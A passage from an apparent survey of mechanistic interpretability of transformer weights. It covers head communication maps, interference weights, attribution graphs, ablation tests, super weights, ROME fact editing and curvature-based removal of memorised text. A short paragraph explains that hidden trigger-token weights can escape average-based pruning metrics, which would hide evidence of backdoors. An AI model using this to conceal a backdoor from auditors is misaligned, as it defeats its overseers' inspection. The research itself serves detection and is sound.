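Most of this research began with heads whose function was already known. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang instead calculated the coupling coefficient for every possible connection in seven models (three sizes of GPT-2, GPT-Neo-125M and three Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters). The map includes heads, neurons, the embedding, the unembedding and, in models that have one, the matrix of position vectors. GPT-2 small has 633 million possible connections and Pythia-6.9B has 134 billion. Wang rearranged the formula to avoid multiplying large matrices, and mapped GPT-2 small in 15 seconds and Pythia-6.9B in 11 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

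Wang compared the scores with those expected if one component's directions were rotated at random while its singular values stayed the same, and with those in untrained models. In untrained models, only 2% to 3% of head pairs scored more than two standard deviations above the random-rotation baseline, and a similar share scored that far below it. After training, 55% of the K-composition scores in GPT-2 small were that far above the baseline and 34% were that far below. A score below the baseline means that one head reads unusually little of what another writes. Such scores were especially common for V-composition, where they outnumbered scores above the baseline in all seven models. In the two Pythia models that Wang followed through training, strong coupling appeared within the first 1,000 training steps, while most of the below-baseline pairs developed later.

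Nearly half of all head connections in GPT-2 small are significantly above the first baseline, so it cannot pick out the exceptional ones. The second baseline compares each connection with others of the same type that span the same number of layers. Wang set the threshold so that no more than about 5% of the selected connections should be false positives, meaning connections whose scores are ordinary for their type. This selected 1,051 of the 28,512 possible connections between heads. The threshold does not indicate whether the model uses a selected connection.

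A standard clustering algorithm then divided the connected heads into five communities, each spanning at least eight of the model's twelve layers. One community of 30 heads contained all five known induction heads and two of the three main name-movers. The same known previous-token head also had the highest K-composition score with all five induction heads. The whole-head score therefore worked well for K-composition, where Merullo and colleagues found no narrow channel. This would be expected if the K-composition signal is spread over many directions.

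The map is less exact for the Pythia models because they use rotary position embeddings and Wang's formula leaves out the rotation. The Q- and K-composition scores therefore strictly describe only attention from a position to itself.

### Removing a community of heads

Wang tested the map by giving each model a sequence of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The drop in loss from the first half to the second measures how well the model copies from context. Freezing the 30 heads, as described earlier, removed 94.7% of this ability in GPT-2 small.

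Freezing only the five induction heads removed 60.8%, and freezing the other 25 heads removed 72.9%. These add up to more than 100%, so the two groups must overlap in what they do. Of those 25, freezing the previous-token head alone removed 1.9% and freezing the other 24 removed 13.5%, far less than freezing all 25 together. The heads apparently compensate for one another, which makes them hard to find by ablating a few at a time.

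Wang repeated the experiment on five more models. The table below shows the share of copying ability that each ablation removed. The last two columns are for equally large random sets of heads, drawn either from the same layers as the community or only from heads outside it.

| Model | Heads in community | Five induction heads | Whole community | Random, same layers | Random, outside community |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
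| GPT-2 small | 30 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 1.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

The results are clearest for GPT-2 small and medium. In GPT-2 medium, removing the community did damage, but removing only the five heads that looked most like induction heads did little. The GPT-Neo results provide no real evidence, because removing random sets of heads was almost as damaging. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contained 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, so half of the same-layer comparison set had to come from the community itself. Removing the GPT-2 large community raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, far more than losing copying alone would.

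Wang chose this community because its function was already known. The experiment is good evidence that the map groups induction heads with other heads that support them. Wang did not ablate the other four communities in GPT-2 small, so the experiment provides no evidence that they have a function. Ablating them would also have been a stricter comparison than ablating random sets of heads, which usually have fewer strong connections to one another.

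### Two directions for copying

Wang also used the couplings to look for directions in the stream that copying depends on. The method adds up each direction's squared coupling with the query, key, value and output matrices of every head, and with the embedding and unembedding. Of the ten directions with the highest totals, Wang kept the two whose tie to position was strongest relative to their tie to token content, because induction heads depend on the order of tokens. Deleting these two directions from the stream at every layer removed 82% to 96% of copying ability in six models, while deleting two random directions removed at most 3%.

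But the deletion also raised the loss on ordinary text by between 1.3 and 9.7 nats, compared with at most 0.2 for random directions. In GPT-2 small, where the increase was 1.6, the deletion mostly damaged copying. The loss on the first half of the random sequence rose only from 12.56 to 12.84, while the loss on the repeated half rose from 0.25 to 11.89. In Pythia-2.8B, the loss on ordinary text rose by 9.7 nats. Uniform guessing gives a loss of 10.8, so Pythia had lost most of its ability to predict text, which would explain why it also stopped copying.

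Other methods of choosing two directions removed slightly more copying ability in three of the six models. They harmed performance on ordinary text more in the two GPT-2 models among these, but less in Pythia-2.8B. The method also doesn't always work from weights alone. GPT-2 stores its position vectors in a matrix, but the Pythia models don't, so Wang had to estimate how they represent position by running them on random tokens.

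### Wires between neurons

For two neurons, the coupling coefficient is the absolute cosine similarity between the vector one writes and the vector the other reads. GPT-2 small has about 623 million pairs in which one neuron is in an earlier layer than the other. If their directions were random, about 14 pairs would score above 0.2, but Wang found 140,927. Wang calls pairs that score above 0.5 wires and found 2,066 of them, while random directions would produce essentially none. The highest score was 0.89. All seven models had wires, from 376 in GPT-Neo to 6,001 in GPT-2 large.

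The map can also rank neurons by how strongly they connect to the five induction heads. In GPT-2 small, freezing the top 100 neurons at their average activations removed less than 1% of copying ability. Freezing the top 1,000, or 2.7% of all neurons, removed 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for random neurons from the same layers. The ranking therefore helps identify neurons that support copying, but no small group of them is essential. In Pythia-160m, freezing the top 1,000 removed 37.1% of copying ability, but it also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.42 nats, compared with 0.09 for random neurons.

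This experiment tested connections from neurons to heads, not the wires between neurons. The evidence that the model uses those wires is correlational. On ordinary text, the activations of wired pairs of neurons had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. The first neuron may help drive the second, but two neurons that respond to the same property of the text would also fire together without any signal passing between them. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to change the first neuron's output and measure the effect on the second. The map shows where a signal could travel, but even a strong connection may have no effect when the model runs.

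## Why a strong connection may do nothing

Interference weights exist only because directions in the residual stream overlap. They can be as large as the connections a model relies on, so researchers cannot use the coupling coefficient to distinguish the two. Interference weights would remain even if researchers knew exactly which features a model uses, because the connections between those features would still pass through the residual stream, where directions overlap.

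### Five features in two dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues studied the geometry with a small network that compresses a list of features $x$ into fewer dimensions and then tries to recover it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Each column of $W$ is one feature's direction, and the bias $b$ is a constant that the network adds to each output. The product $W^\top W$ contains the virtual weights from every feature to every output. When each feature was zero 90% of the time, the network arranged the directions of five features as a pentagon in two dimensions, with neighbouring directions 72 degrees apart.

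If every direction has length 1, the virtual weight between two features is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for features two steps apart. The features are unrelated, so a network with five dimensions would set all these weights to 0. The table shows how the pentagon behaves with a bias of −0.31.

| Features switched on | Five readings before the bias | Five outputs |
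|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 and 5 | 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5, 0.19 | 0.31, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In the first row, the ReLU removes the negative readings and the bias removes the two false readings of 0.31, so two strong connections have no effect on the output. The bias also weakens the correct output, but longer direction vectors can compensate for this.

In the second row, features 2 and 5, the neighbours of feature 1, are both on. Their interference adds up to 0.62, which is too much for the bias to cancel. The network outputs feature 1, which is off, and misses the two features that are on. But if each feature is on 1% of the time, independently of the others, features 2 and 5 are on together only once in 10,000 inputs. These errors are rare enough that the network still does better overall by storing five features instead of two. When the features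 were on all the time, the network stored only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other.

### Which weights count as interference

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) treat the same network as a very simple circuit that copies each feature to its output. Their informal note, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, which they describe as very preliminary, considers two definitions of interference. The first is the difference between the observed weights and those of an ideal network that has room for every feature. Under the second, a virtual weight is interference if removing it alone does not raise the loss. The definitions can disagree. If the ideal weight is 1 and the observed weight is 0.7, the interference is −0.3 under the first definition, but the whole weight counts as real under the second because removing it raises the loss.

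Olah and colleagues trained two copies of a network with 100 features in 20 dimensions, using different random seeds. The real weights were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one copy did not predict those in the other. Bricken and colleagues had found a similar pattern when they compared how matching features affected the next token in two language models, which suggests that such models have interference too.

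Ignoring small weights could remove most of the interference in this network, but that fails in real models. For a feature that responds to base64, a way of writing binary data as text, the sensible connections and the apparent interference overlapped in size. Olah and colleagues reproduced the overlap with a harder task, in which the network had to compute connections between 128 features using 16 dimensions.

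Applying either definition to a large model would take an enormous amount of computation, because the number of connections grows with the square of the number of features. With 30 million features, there are 900 trillion pairs. The note therefore tests four proxies that need less computation: the size of a weight, how often it has an effect, its average effect, and its average effect when cases where the target is strongly active count for more.

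The last of these comes from Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, who extracted features with transcoders. A transcoder is a separately trained layer that imitates an MLP using many more units, only a few of which are active at once. If $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the activations of the source and target features and $V_{ij}$ is the virtual weight between them, the score is

$$\text{TWERA}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

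where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over text. A virtual weight of 0.8 between features that are never active together scores 0. In an 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues looked at a feature that promotes names of games. Many of its largest virtual weights led to unrelated features, but many more of the connections made sense after they ranked them by TWERA.

Some tiny virtual weights receive high TWERA scores because the features they connect are often active together, so the ranking can reflect the text more than the weights. *Circuit Insights* (2025) criticises TWERA for this dependence on the choice of data. The score also misses inhibition. If one feature always prevents another from firing, the two are never active together, so their connection scores 0 even if it is important.

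In the toy network, the proxies looked much more promising when Olah and colleagues measured the total benefit of the weights selected, rather than how many of the real weights were among them. A more ambitious idea is to reconstruct the ideal weights mathematically, as compressed sensing reconstructs a signal from a few measurements. This requires each weight in the small network to be a sum of contributions from the ideal ones, which is not always true. Suppose a network doubles two features that it stores in one dimension, one as positive numbers and the other as negative. A single weight of 2 doubles both features, and there is no sensible way to divide it between them.

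### Every connection in a one-layer model

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, identified interference weights in a trained transformer. Their model had one layer, four attention heads, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and 2.9 million parameters. It had no layer normalisation, so they could calculate the virtual weights exactly. They replaced the MLP with a transcoder that had 4,096 features and kept its errors as a separate correction. They then wrote out every connection:

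| From | To | Virtual weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Current token or position | Next-token logit | 21 |
| Current token or position | MLP feature | 21 |
| MLP feature | Next-token logit | 17 |
| Attended token or position, through a head | Next-token logit | 84 |
| Attended token or position, through a head | MLP feature | 84 |
| Pair of tokens or positions | Attention score | 105 |

The total is about 331 million, over 100 times the number of parameters, so these weights cannot vary independently. For example, the 2.1 million numbers in the embedding and unembedding matrices determine almost 17 million direct connections between tokens, so a change that improves one connection alters many others.

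Turner and colleagues scored the virtual weights in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much a weight changes the model's predictions, in terms of the KL divergence between the predictions with and without it:

$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}_p(a)\big]$$

Here $a$ lists how much the weight adds to each logit, and $\text{Var}_p$ is the variance of $a$ when each token counts in proportion to its predicted probability $p$. For a weight that affects a single token's logit, the formula becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}[(sw)^2\,p(1-p)]$, where $s$ is the activation of the source and $p$ is that token's probability. A weight that adds 2 to the logit of a token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of 0.000002 nats. A weight that adds only 0.5 to the logit of a token with a probability of 30% has an effectiveness of 0.026 nats, about 13,000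 times as much.

Helpfulness measures whether the change makes the predictions better or worse:

$$\text{helpfulness}(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{loss without } w - \text{loss with } w\big]$$

Suppose a weight adds 2 to a token's logit, raising its probability to 1%. If that token is correct, removing the weight raises the loss by 1.99 nats. If another token is correct, removing it lowers the loss by 0.009 nats. The weight is therefore helpful overall if its token is correct at least once in about 230 uses. Measuring helpfulness takes a lot of text because a weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others. Turner and colleagues calculated the effectiveness of all 331 million weights on 537 million tokens of text, but measured helpfulness only for selected examples and random samples.

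Turner and colleagues' main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", in which the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" promotes "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. The weight can therefore only raise the loss, but it raises it very little because the rest of the model makes "utions" very unlikely whenever "IN" appears. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the best weights from "IN". When they ranked the weights by effectiveness instead of size, "T" came first and "E" second, followed by other plausible endings in capitals.

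Large weights are misleading for some features but not for others. A feature for Chinese text had its strongest connections to Chinese punctuation and the first bytes of Chinese characters, and these were among its most helpful connections. But a feature for word endings in European languages, especially French, had its largest weights to Arabic script. Ranking its connections by effectiveness moved the Arabic tokens down, but left some harmful weights among the helpful ones.

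One example of why inhibition matters is a feature that fires on line breaks in blocks of computer code. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, and the weight from the line-break token is small. The inputs from position are irrelevant because the direct inputs and those arriving through attention almost cancel out. Attention to tokens such as "public" gives the feature a similar input at line breaks and at other kinds of white space, but large negative weights stop it from firing on the other white space. Turner and colleagues identified these negative weights by their effectiveness, which they measured by calculating what the feature would do without each weight. This method can detect weights that keep a feature off.

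Across the whole model, the least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss. Moderately effective weights included both helpful and harmful ones, while all the sampled weights in the most effective range were helpful. In each of the six groups, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Training leaves many harmful connections in place, but only where they have little effect on the output.

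### Why pruning did not make the model readable

If most virtual weights are ineffective, deleting them might leave a set small enough for a person to read. Turner and colleagues removed weights starting with the least effective. Removing 70% raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07, from an original loss of 3.38. Deleting the smallest weights first did much more damage. But the remaining 15% is still about 50 million of the 331 million virtual weights, in a model with only 2.9 million parameters. With 1% left, roughly as many as the model has parameters, performance was much worse.

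A better score is unlikely to solve the problem, because so many of the weights help. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. Measurement noise alone would make about half of all useless weights look helpful, but the share of weights with a statistically clear benefit was still in the tens of percent. Tens of millions of helpful weights would therefore remain.

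However, Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping only 2.43% of the weights, about 8 million, would preserve 90% of the total measured benefit, and keeping 13.6% would preserve 99%. These estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, but removing many together could do more or less damage than that sum. Finding the best 2.43% would also require measuring how much each weight helps, which takes a lot of computation even for this model.

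Turner and colleagues think the main problem is the choice of units, or basis. Suppose any of 1,000 tokens that end a word can precede any of 2,000 tokens that begin one. Connecting the tokens directly takes two million weights. Connecting them through a single unit for "a word has just ended" takes only 3,000, with 1,000 into the unit and 2,000 out of it. The same computation can therefore be dense in one basis and sparse in another. Their transcoder also had several features with more than one meaning, and the four attention heads probably did several jobs each. Learned decomposition and sparse training try to avoid this problem.

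The proportions may differ in larger models. This one trained on only about 98 million tokens, and its loss was still falling when training stopped. The "utions" example is more robust, because it involves a connection between two vocabulary tokens and doesn't depend on the transcoder's quality.

### Whether interference matters for safety

Whether researchers can ignore interference weights depends on what they want to know. To find out whether a model has learned to deceive its users, for instance, they would look for connections that training strengthened because they reduced the loss, and interference weights did not arise that way. Olah and colleagues think researchers studying alignment can quite likely ignore interference weights, or at least that these matter much less than real weights, but they are not fully convinced. They suggest that the answer may determine whether researchers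 can analyse a whole model from its weights.

Interference matters more when someone is trying to make the model fail. Adversarial examples are inputs with small, deliberate changes that cause a network to make mistakes. In the pentagon, an attacker who switches on features 2 and 5 can make the network output feature 1. With more features, each change can be much smaller. If 100 features each have a virtual weight of 0.05 to a target, raising all of them by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the target's input, enough to overcome a bias of −0.31. Ordinary inputs almost never combine features in this way.

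Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to such attacks as superposition formed, but they hesitated to say how much this explains adversarial examples in practice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested whether each affects the other. In toy networks, increasing superposition generally made attacks more effective, and training the networks to resist attacks reduced superposition. For ResNet18, an image classifier, they could test only whether training for resistance reduces superposition. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of attack-resistant versions more accurately, which suggests that these versions had less superposition but does not measure it directly.

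In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts when they gave a toy network enough dimensions for all its features. In image classifiers, the overlaps between classes helped predict how an attack aimed at one class would change the scores of the others. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that networks can also be vulnerable for other reasons. Neither study tested language models.

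Effectiveness and helpfulness are averages over ordinary text, so they do not show which weights are safe to ignore. A weight from a trigger token that never appears in that text scores zero on both, even if it would control the model's behaviour when the trigger appeared. Deleting ineffective weights before looking for hidden behaviour could therefore delete the evidence of that behaviour.

### Explaining one prompt at a time

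Researchers can avoid much of the problem by explaining a single output instead of the whole model. Olah and colleagues say that this was their main reason for studying attribution graphs, which Ameisen and colleagues developed for language models including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. To build a graph, they run the model on one prompt and replace its MLPs with transcoder features. They fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values for that prompt, and add error terms for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. Each feature's input is then a simple sum of contributions from earlier features:

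$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is its virtual weight to the target, including routes through the fixed attention patterns. If the source is inactive, its contribution is zero, however large the weight. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, but only about 235 were active at an average token, so nearly all possible connections are absent from the graph. Interference between two active features rightly remains in the graph because it affects the output on that prompt.

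One graph showed how the model completed an invented acronym, writing "DAG" after "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". Features for the name's last three words promoted the words' first letters in the right order. Ameisen and colleagues also tested graphs by switching features off in the original model. The graphs' estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects.

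The main limitation of this approach is that a graph describes one prompt, and its features may not play the same role in another. When Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during", no feature was active on all of them. The graphs also do not explain attention. When an induction head copies a name from earlier in the text, the graph shows where the name came from, but not why the head attended there.

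Graphs also normally omit inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the behaviour. For example, Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answered a question, researchers have to think to look for the features that stayed off. Error terms can also dominate the graph on unusual prompts. When a request for malware was written in scrambled letters, almost everything at the scrambled tokens was error, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace why the model refused.

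Even a transcoder that reproduces the MLPs' outputs may use a different mechanism. Without the prompt-specific corrections, the best version for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. With the corrections, the outputs match exactly on the chosen prompt, but the two models can still react differently to a change. In tests, the effects of a change were fairly similar in the two models one layer later but diverged considerably over the following layers.

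Researchers can still read general connections from virtual weights if the task is narrow enough. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the connections among these features made sense. For example, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 promoted answers ending in 5. The researchers could check each feature's meaning against every possible sum, but such a complete check is impossible for most tasks people give a language model.

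## Removing and editing weights

A weight that looks important may do nothing when the model runs, so researchers delete or change weights and measure what happens. They need different evidence to show that a part is necessary for a behaviour (the behaviour disappears without it), sufficient for it (the behaviour survives without the rest of the model), or specific to it (other abilities don't depend on the part).

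### What a deletion can show

If deleting a part lowers performance much more than deleting comparable random parts, that is evidence that the part is necessary. This test can miss a part that matters when another part has the same effect. Suppose two heads each add 3 to the logit of the right answer, and the only serious competitor has a logit of 0. The right answer then has a probability of 99.8%. Deleting either head lowers this to 95.3%, but the model still answers correctly, so a measure of accuracy would show no change. Deleting both lowers it to 50%. Researchers therefore need to delete parts in groups as well as singly, and to measure probabilities or logits as well as accuracy.

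When a behaviour needs two parts of the model at once, deleting either one removes the whole behaviour. The two effects then add up to 200%, so we can't read them as each part's share of responsibility.

The result also depends on what replaces the deleted part. If a neuron always outputs about 5, later components may rely on that constant. Setting the neuron to zero would then cause a lot of damage, while freezing it at its average would cause almost none.

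To test sufficiency, researchers keep the chosen part of the model and ablate everything else. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* calls a circuit faithful if this preserves the model's output. In practice, researchers often set the rest of the model to its average activations instead of removing it, so the circuit is sufficient only in combination with those averages. Testing a random circuit of the same size shows how much the averages achieve on their own. In a stricter version, adversarial ablation, researchers search for the combination of deletions outside the circuit that does the most damage.

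Specificity is the easiest of the three to get wrong, because a deletion that stops a model from writing sentences will also stop it from naming capitals. Researchers need to test the edited model on ordinary text and closely related tasks, as Elhelo and Geva did after removing the heads they had selected with MAPS. Even if a deletion harms only arithmetic, arithmetic may be more fragile than the other tasks. A second deletion that harms another task and spares arithmetic would rule this out. Neurologists call such a pair of results a double dissociation.

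### Super weights

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) report the most extreme case of general damage in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*. They set a single weight of Llama-7B to zero, and the model began to write gibberish. The table compares deleting this "super weight" with deleting the 7,000 other largest weights, some of which are larger. Average accuracy covers seven tasks, including LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

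| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy | LAMBADA accuracy | Loss on Wikipedia text (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 73.5% | 1.74 |
| Delete the super weight | 35.1% | 0.5% | 7.10 |
| Delete the 7,000 other largest weights | 69.2% | 69.9% | 1.81 |
| Delete the super weight, restore the activation it creates | 50.1% | 12.8% | 6.58 |

Someone who had tested only LAMBADA might have concluded that this weight stores the ability to finish a passage.

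Yu and colleagues found super weights by running a model on one prompt and looking for spikes in the input and output of each MLP's output weight matrix. Entry $j$ of the MLP's output is $\sum_k W_{jk}\,a_k$, where $a_k$ is the activation of neuron $k$. If one neuron's activation and one output entry are both enormous, the weight that joins them is probably responsible for the large output. In the third layer of Llama-7B, the spikes were at neuron 7003 and stream dimension 3968. They deleted the weight and repeated the search until the spikes had largely gone. Most models had at most three super weights, and none had more than six. In the fine-tuned versions they checked, the super weights were in the same places as in the original models.

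Deleting the super weight in Llama-7B reduced the spike in the residual stream by 75% and made common words such as "the" more likely. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%. Restoring the spike recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy but reduced the loss only from 7.10 to 6.58 nats, so the weight must also affect the model in other ways.

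A super weight is a single number only in the coordinates used in training, because rotating the residual stream would spread it over many entries of the weight matrix.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the deletion in five models at the locations Yu and colleagues had published. Loss rose sharply in all five, though OLMo-7B's accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. In five other models, deleting the two largest weights had no measurable effect. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that not every model has super weights, but they didn't search these five for activation spikes. The result mainly confirms that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance.

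They also tried training only the weights they had identified as super weights, which lowered OLMo-1B's accuracy to chance. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of matrix raised its accuracy from 60.7% to 64.2%. They ran that comparison only once, and the paper gives conflicting accounts of how they chose the super weights. Still, the result suggests that adjusting a weight the model needs in order to work may do more harm than good.

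### Where the spikes come from

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, by Sun, Chen and colleagues, described the spikes before Yu and colleagues traced them to individual weights. A few activations were up to 100,000 times larger than others, and their values barely depended on the input.

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) explain how these spikes arise. An early MLP greatly amplifies inputs that point along one direction, and its output grows with the square of the input's component in that direction. The first token of a text can attend only to itself, so attention transforms it in the same way in every prompt and pushes it towards that direction. In seven Llama and Qwen models, over 98% of the vocabulary produced a spike when placed first. Normalisation then turns these tokens into nearly identical vectors, which many heads attend to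 by default. Near the end of the model, another MLP or attention layer cancels the spike.

The same researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models with different designs. Adding a normalisation step after each component reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, while the models predicted text slightly better and used the default position about as often. Language models can therefore work without huge activations, even though existing models fail when someone deletes the weights that create them. An ablation shows what one trained model depends on, but another model might do the same task differently.

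Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, dispute this explanation's assumption that the MLP's Swish function leaves its inputs almost unchanged on spike tokens. This was approximately true in only one of the six models they examined. They trace the spike to a single entry of the MLP's normalised input. In Llama-3.2-1B, this entry was 8.8 for the first token of a random sequence, while all other entries were below 2 in absolute value. When they fed the MLP random numbers, it produced a spike if the largest number was in that entry, but not if the largest was in either of two other entries they show.

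The weights explain why. A gated neuron multiplies two scores that both grow with this entry, so doubling the entry roughly quadruples the neuron's output. One neuron responds to the entry far more strongly than the others, and its output weights have the same shape as the spike. Llama-3.2-1B is one of the five models in which Subramanian and colleagues found no effect, so it may have super weights that their ranking by size missed.

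### Rewriting a fact

Editing replaces a weight's value instead of deleting it. Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced the best-known method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), in 2022. They first used causal tracing to look for where a model stores a fact. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 92.3%. Adding random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle" reduces this to 0.1%. They then copy activations from the original run into the noisy one, a few layers at a time, and measure how much of the probability returns. On average, copying activations from early to middle MLP layers restored the most.

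ROME uses a version of the key-value view of MLPs in which the key $k_*$ is the whole pattern of neuron activations at the subject's last token, and the output matrix $W$ turns it into a value. Optimisation finds a value $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer. The edit is then

$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

where $C$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over keys from ordinary text. Multiplying $W'$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. Other keys change in proportion to their overlap with $C^{-1}k_*$. If $C$ were the identity matrix, a key of the same length with a cosine similarity of 0.1 to $k_*$ would receive a tenth of the change. Using the real $C$ steers the edit away from directions that are common in ordinary text. MEMIT, the same group's extension, edits thousands of facts together and spreads the change over several layers.

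*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that tracing results barely predicted how well ROME could edit a fact at a given layer of GPT-J. Many people had taken the success of the edits as evidence that tracing had found where the facts were. But for many of the 652 facts tested, tracing pointed to layers outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit. If tracing finds the right place to edit, ROME should work best on a fact in the layers where tracing has the largest effect. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%.

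ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But they found the same lack of connection with other editing methods, success measures, models and datasets. They also made the editing task as similar to tracing as possible, by requiring the edit to restore the right answer when the subject is noisy. Tracing then had some predictive value, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

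One possible explanation is that an edit can work without replacing the stored fact, which may still be in the weights. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so a change in one layer can outweigh another layer's output.

### Control without storage

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar problem when studying truthfulness. They used probes to select 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned version of Llama. Adding a simple vector to these heads' outputs made the model more truthful, and doing the same at random heads worked much less well. This looks like well-controlled evidence that the selected heads are special.

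They then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads instead of using a simple vector. Editing the selected heads now worked about as well as editing all the heads, but so did editing many of the random sets. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five worked equally well, and none of these five had scored highly with the probes. The first comparison had shown only that the simple vector suited the selected heads. A successful edit is therefore evidence that a location can control a behaviour, but little or no evidence that the model normally produces the behaviour there.

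The same caution applies to trained edits that remove an ability. *SCALPEL* (2026) reports that small edits lowered common-sense reasoning in six models with little change in their perplexity (a measure of how well they predict text) or other abilities. This is good evidence that the edits are specific, but training may have found a place where the ability can be blocked rather than the place that produces it.

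### Separating memorised text from general skills

Researchers can also delete weights to compare how different abilities use them. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) sorted weight directions by curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move along a direction. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 on each of 1,000 texts, and another has a curvature of 100 on a single memorised text and 0 on the rest. The first averages 1 and the second only 0.1, even though the second is much sharper on the memorised text. We would therefore expect to find weights that serve only a few texts in directions with low average curvature.

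Calculating the curvature exactly is impractical for a large model, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation. For each MLP matrix $W$, they collected the incoming activations $a$ and the gradients $g$ at its output, and calculated

$$A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$$

Each eigenvector $v_j$ of $A$, paired with an eigenvector $u_i$ of $G$, gives a rank-one direction $u_i v_j^\top$. The product of the two eigenvalues estimates its curvature. They wrote $W$ as a sum of these directions, kept those with the highest curvature, enough to make up 60% of the total, and deleted the rest. In OLMo-2 7B, they edited two of the MLP matrices in each of three late layers.

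| Ability after the edit | Share of original performance |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Answering questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The curvature method reduced exact recitation of passages from the training data from 99.9% to 3.4%. For a separate set of famous quotations, recitation fell to 16.1%. A method that uses examples of memorised text to learn which weights to delete did nearly as well on the passages (6.0%), but the model still recited 60.0% of the quotations. The curvature method doesn't need such examples to sort the directions, although Merullo and colleagues did use some to choose the layers. Removing small singular values worked about as well in this model but less well in a smaller one.

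In one word problem about sheep, the edited model set out the same steps as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy also fell more on rare facts than on common ones. It dropped by 78% for companies' chief executives but hardly changed for countries' largest cities. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model either memorises sums or calculates them with precise directions that few other tasks use.

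The edit also did some general damage, raising the loss on ordinary text by about 0.18 nats. Arithmetic might suffer most from any damage, because a slightly wrong sum is still wrong. But activations for arithmetic problems lay more along the deleted directions than activations for tasks the model could still do, so the pattern is at least partly due to which directions were deleted. An edit that harmed reasoning but spared arithmetic would be stronger evidence of this.

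### Weights needed for harmful answers

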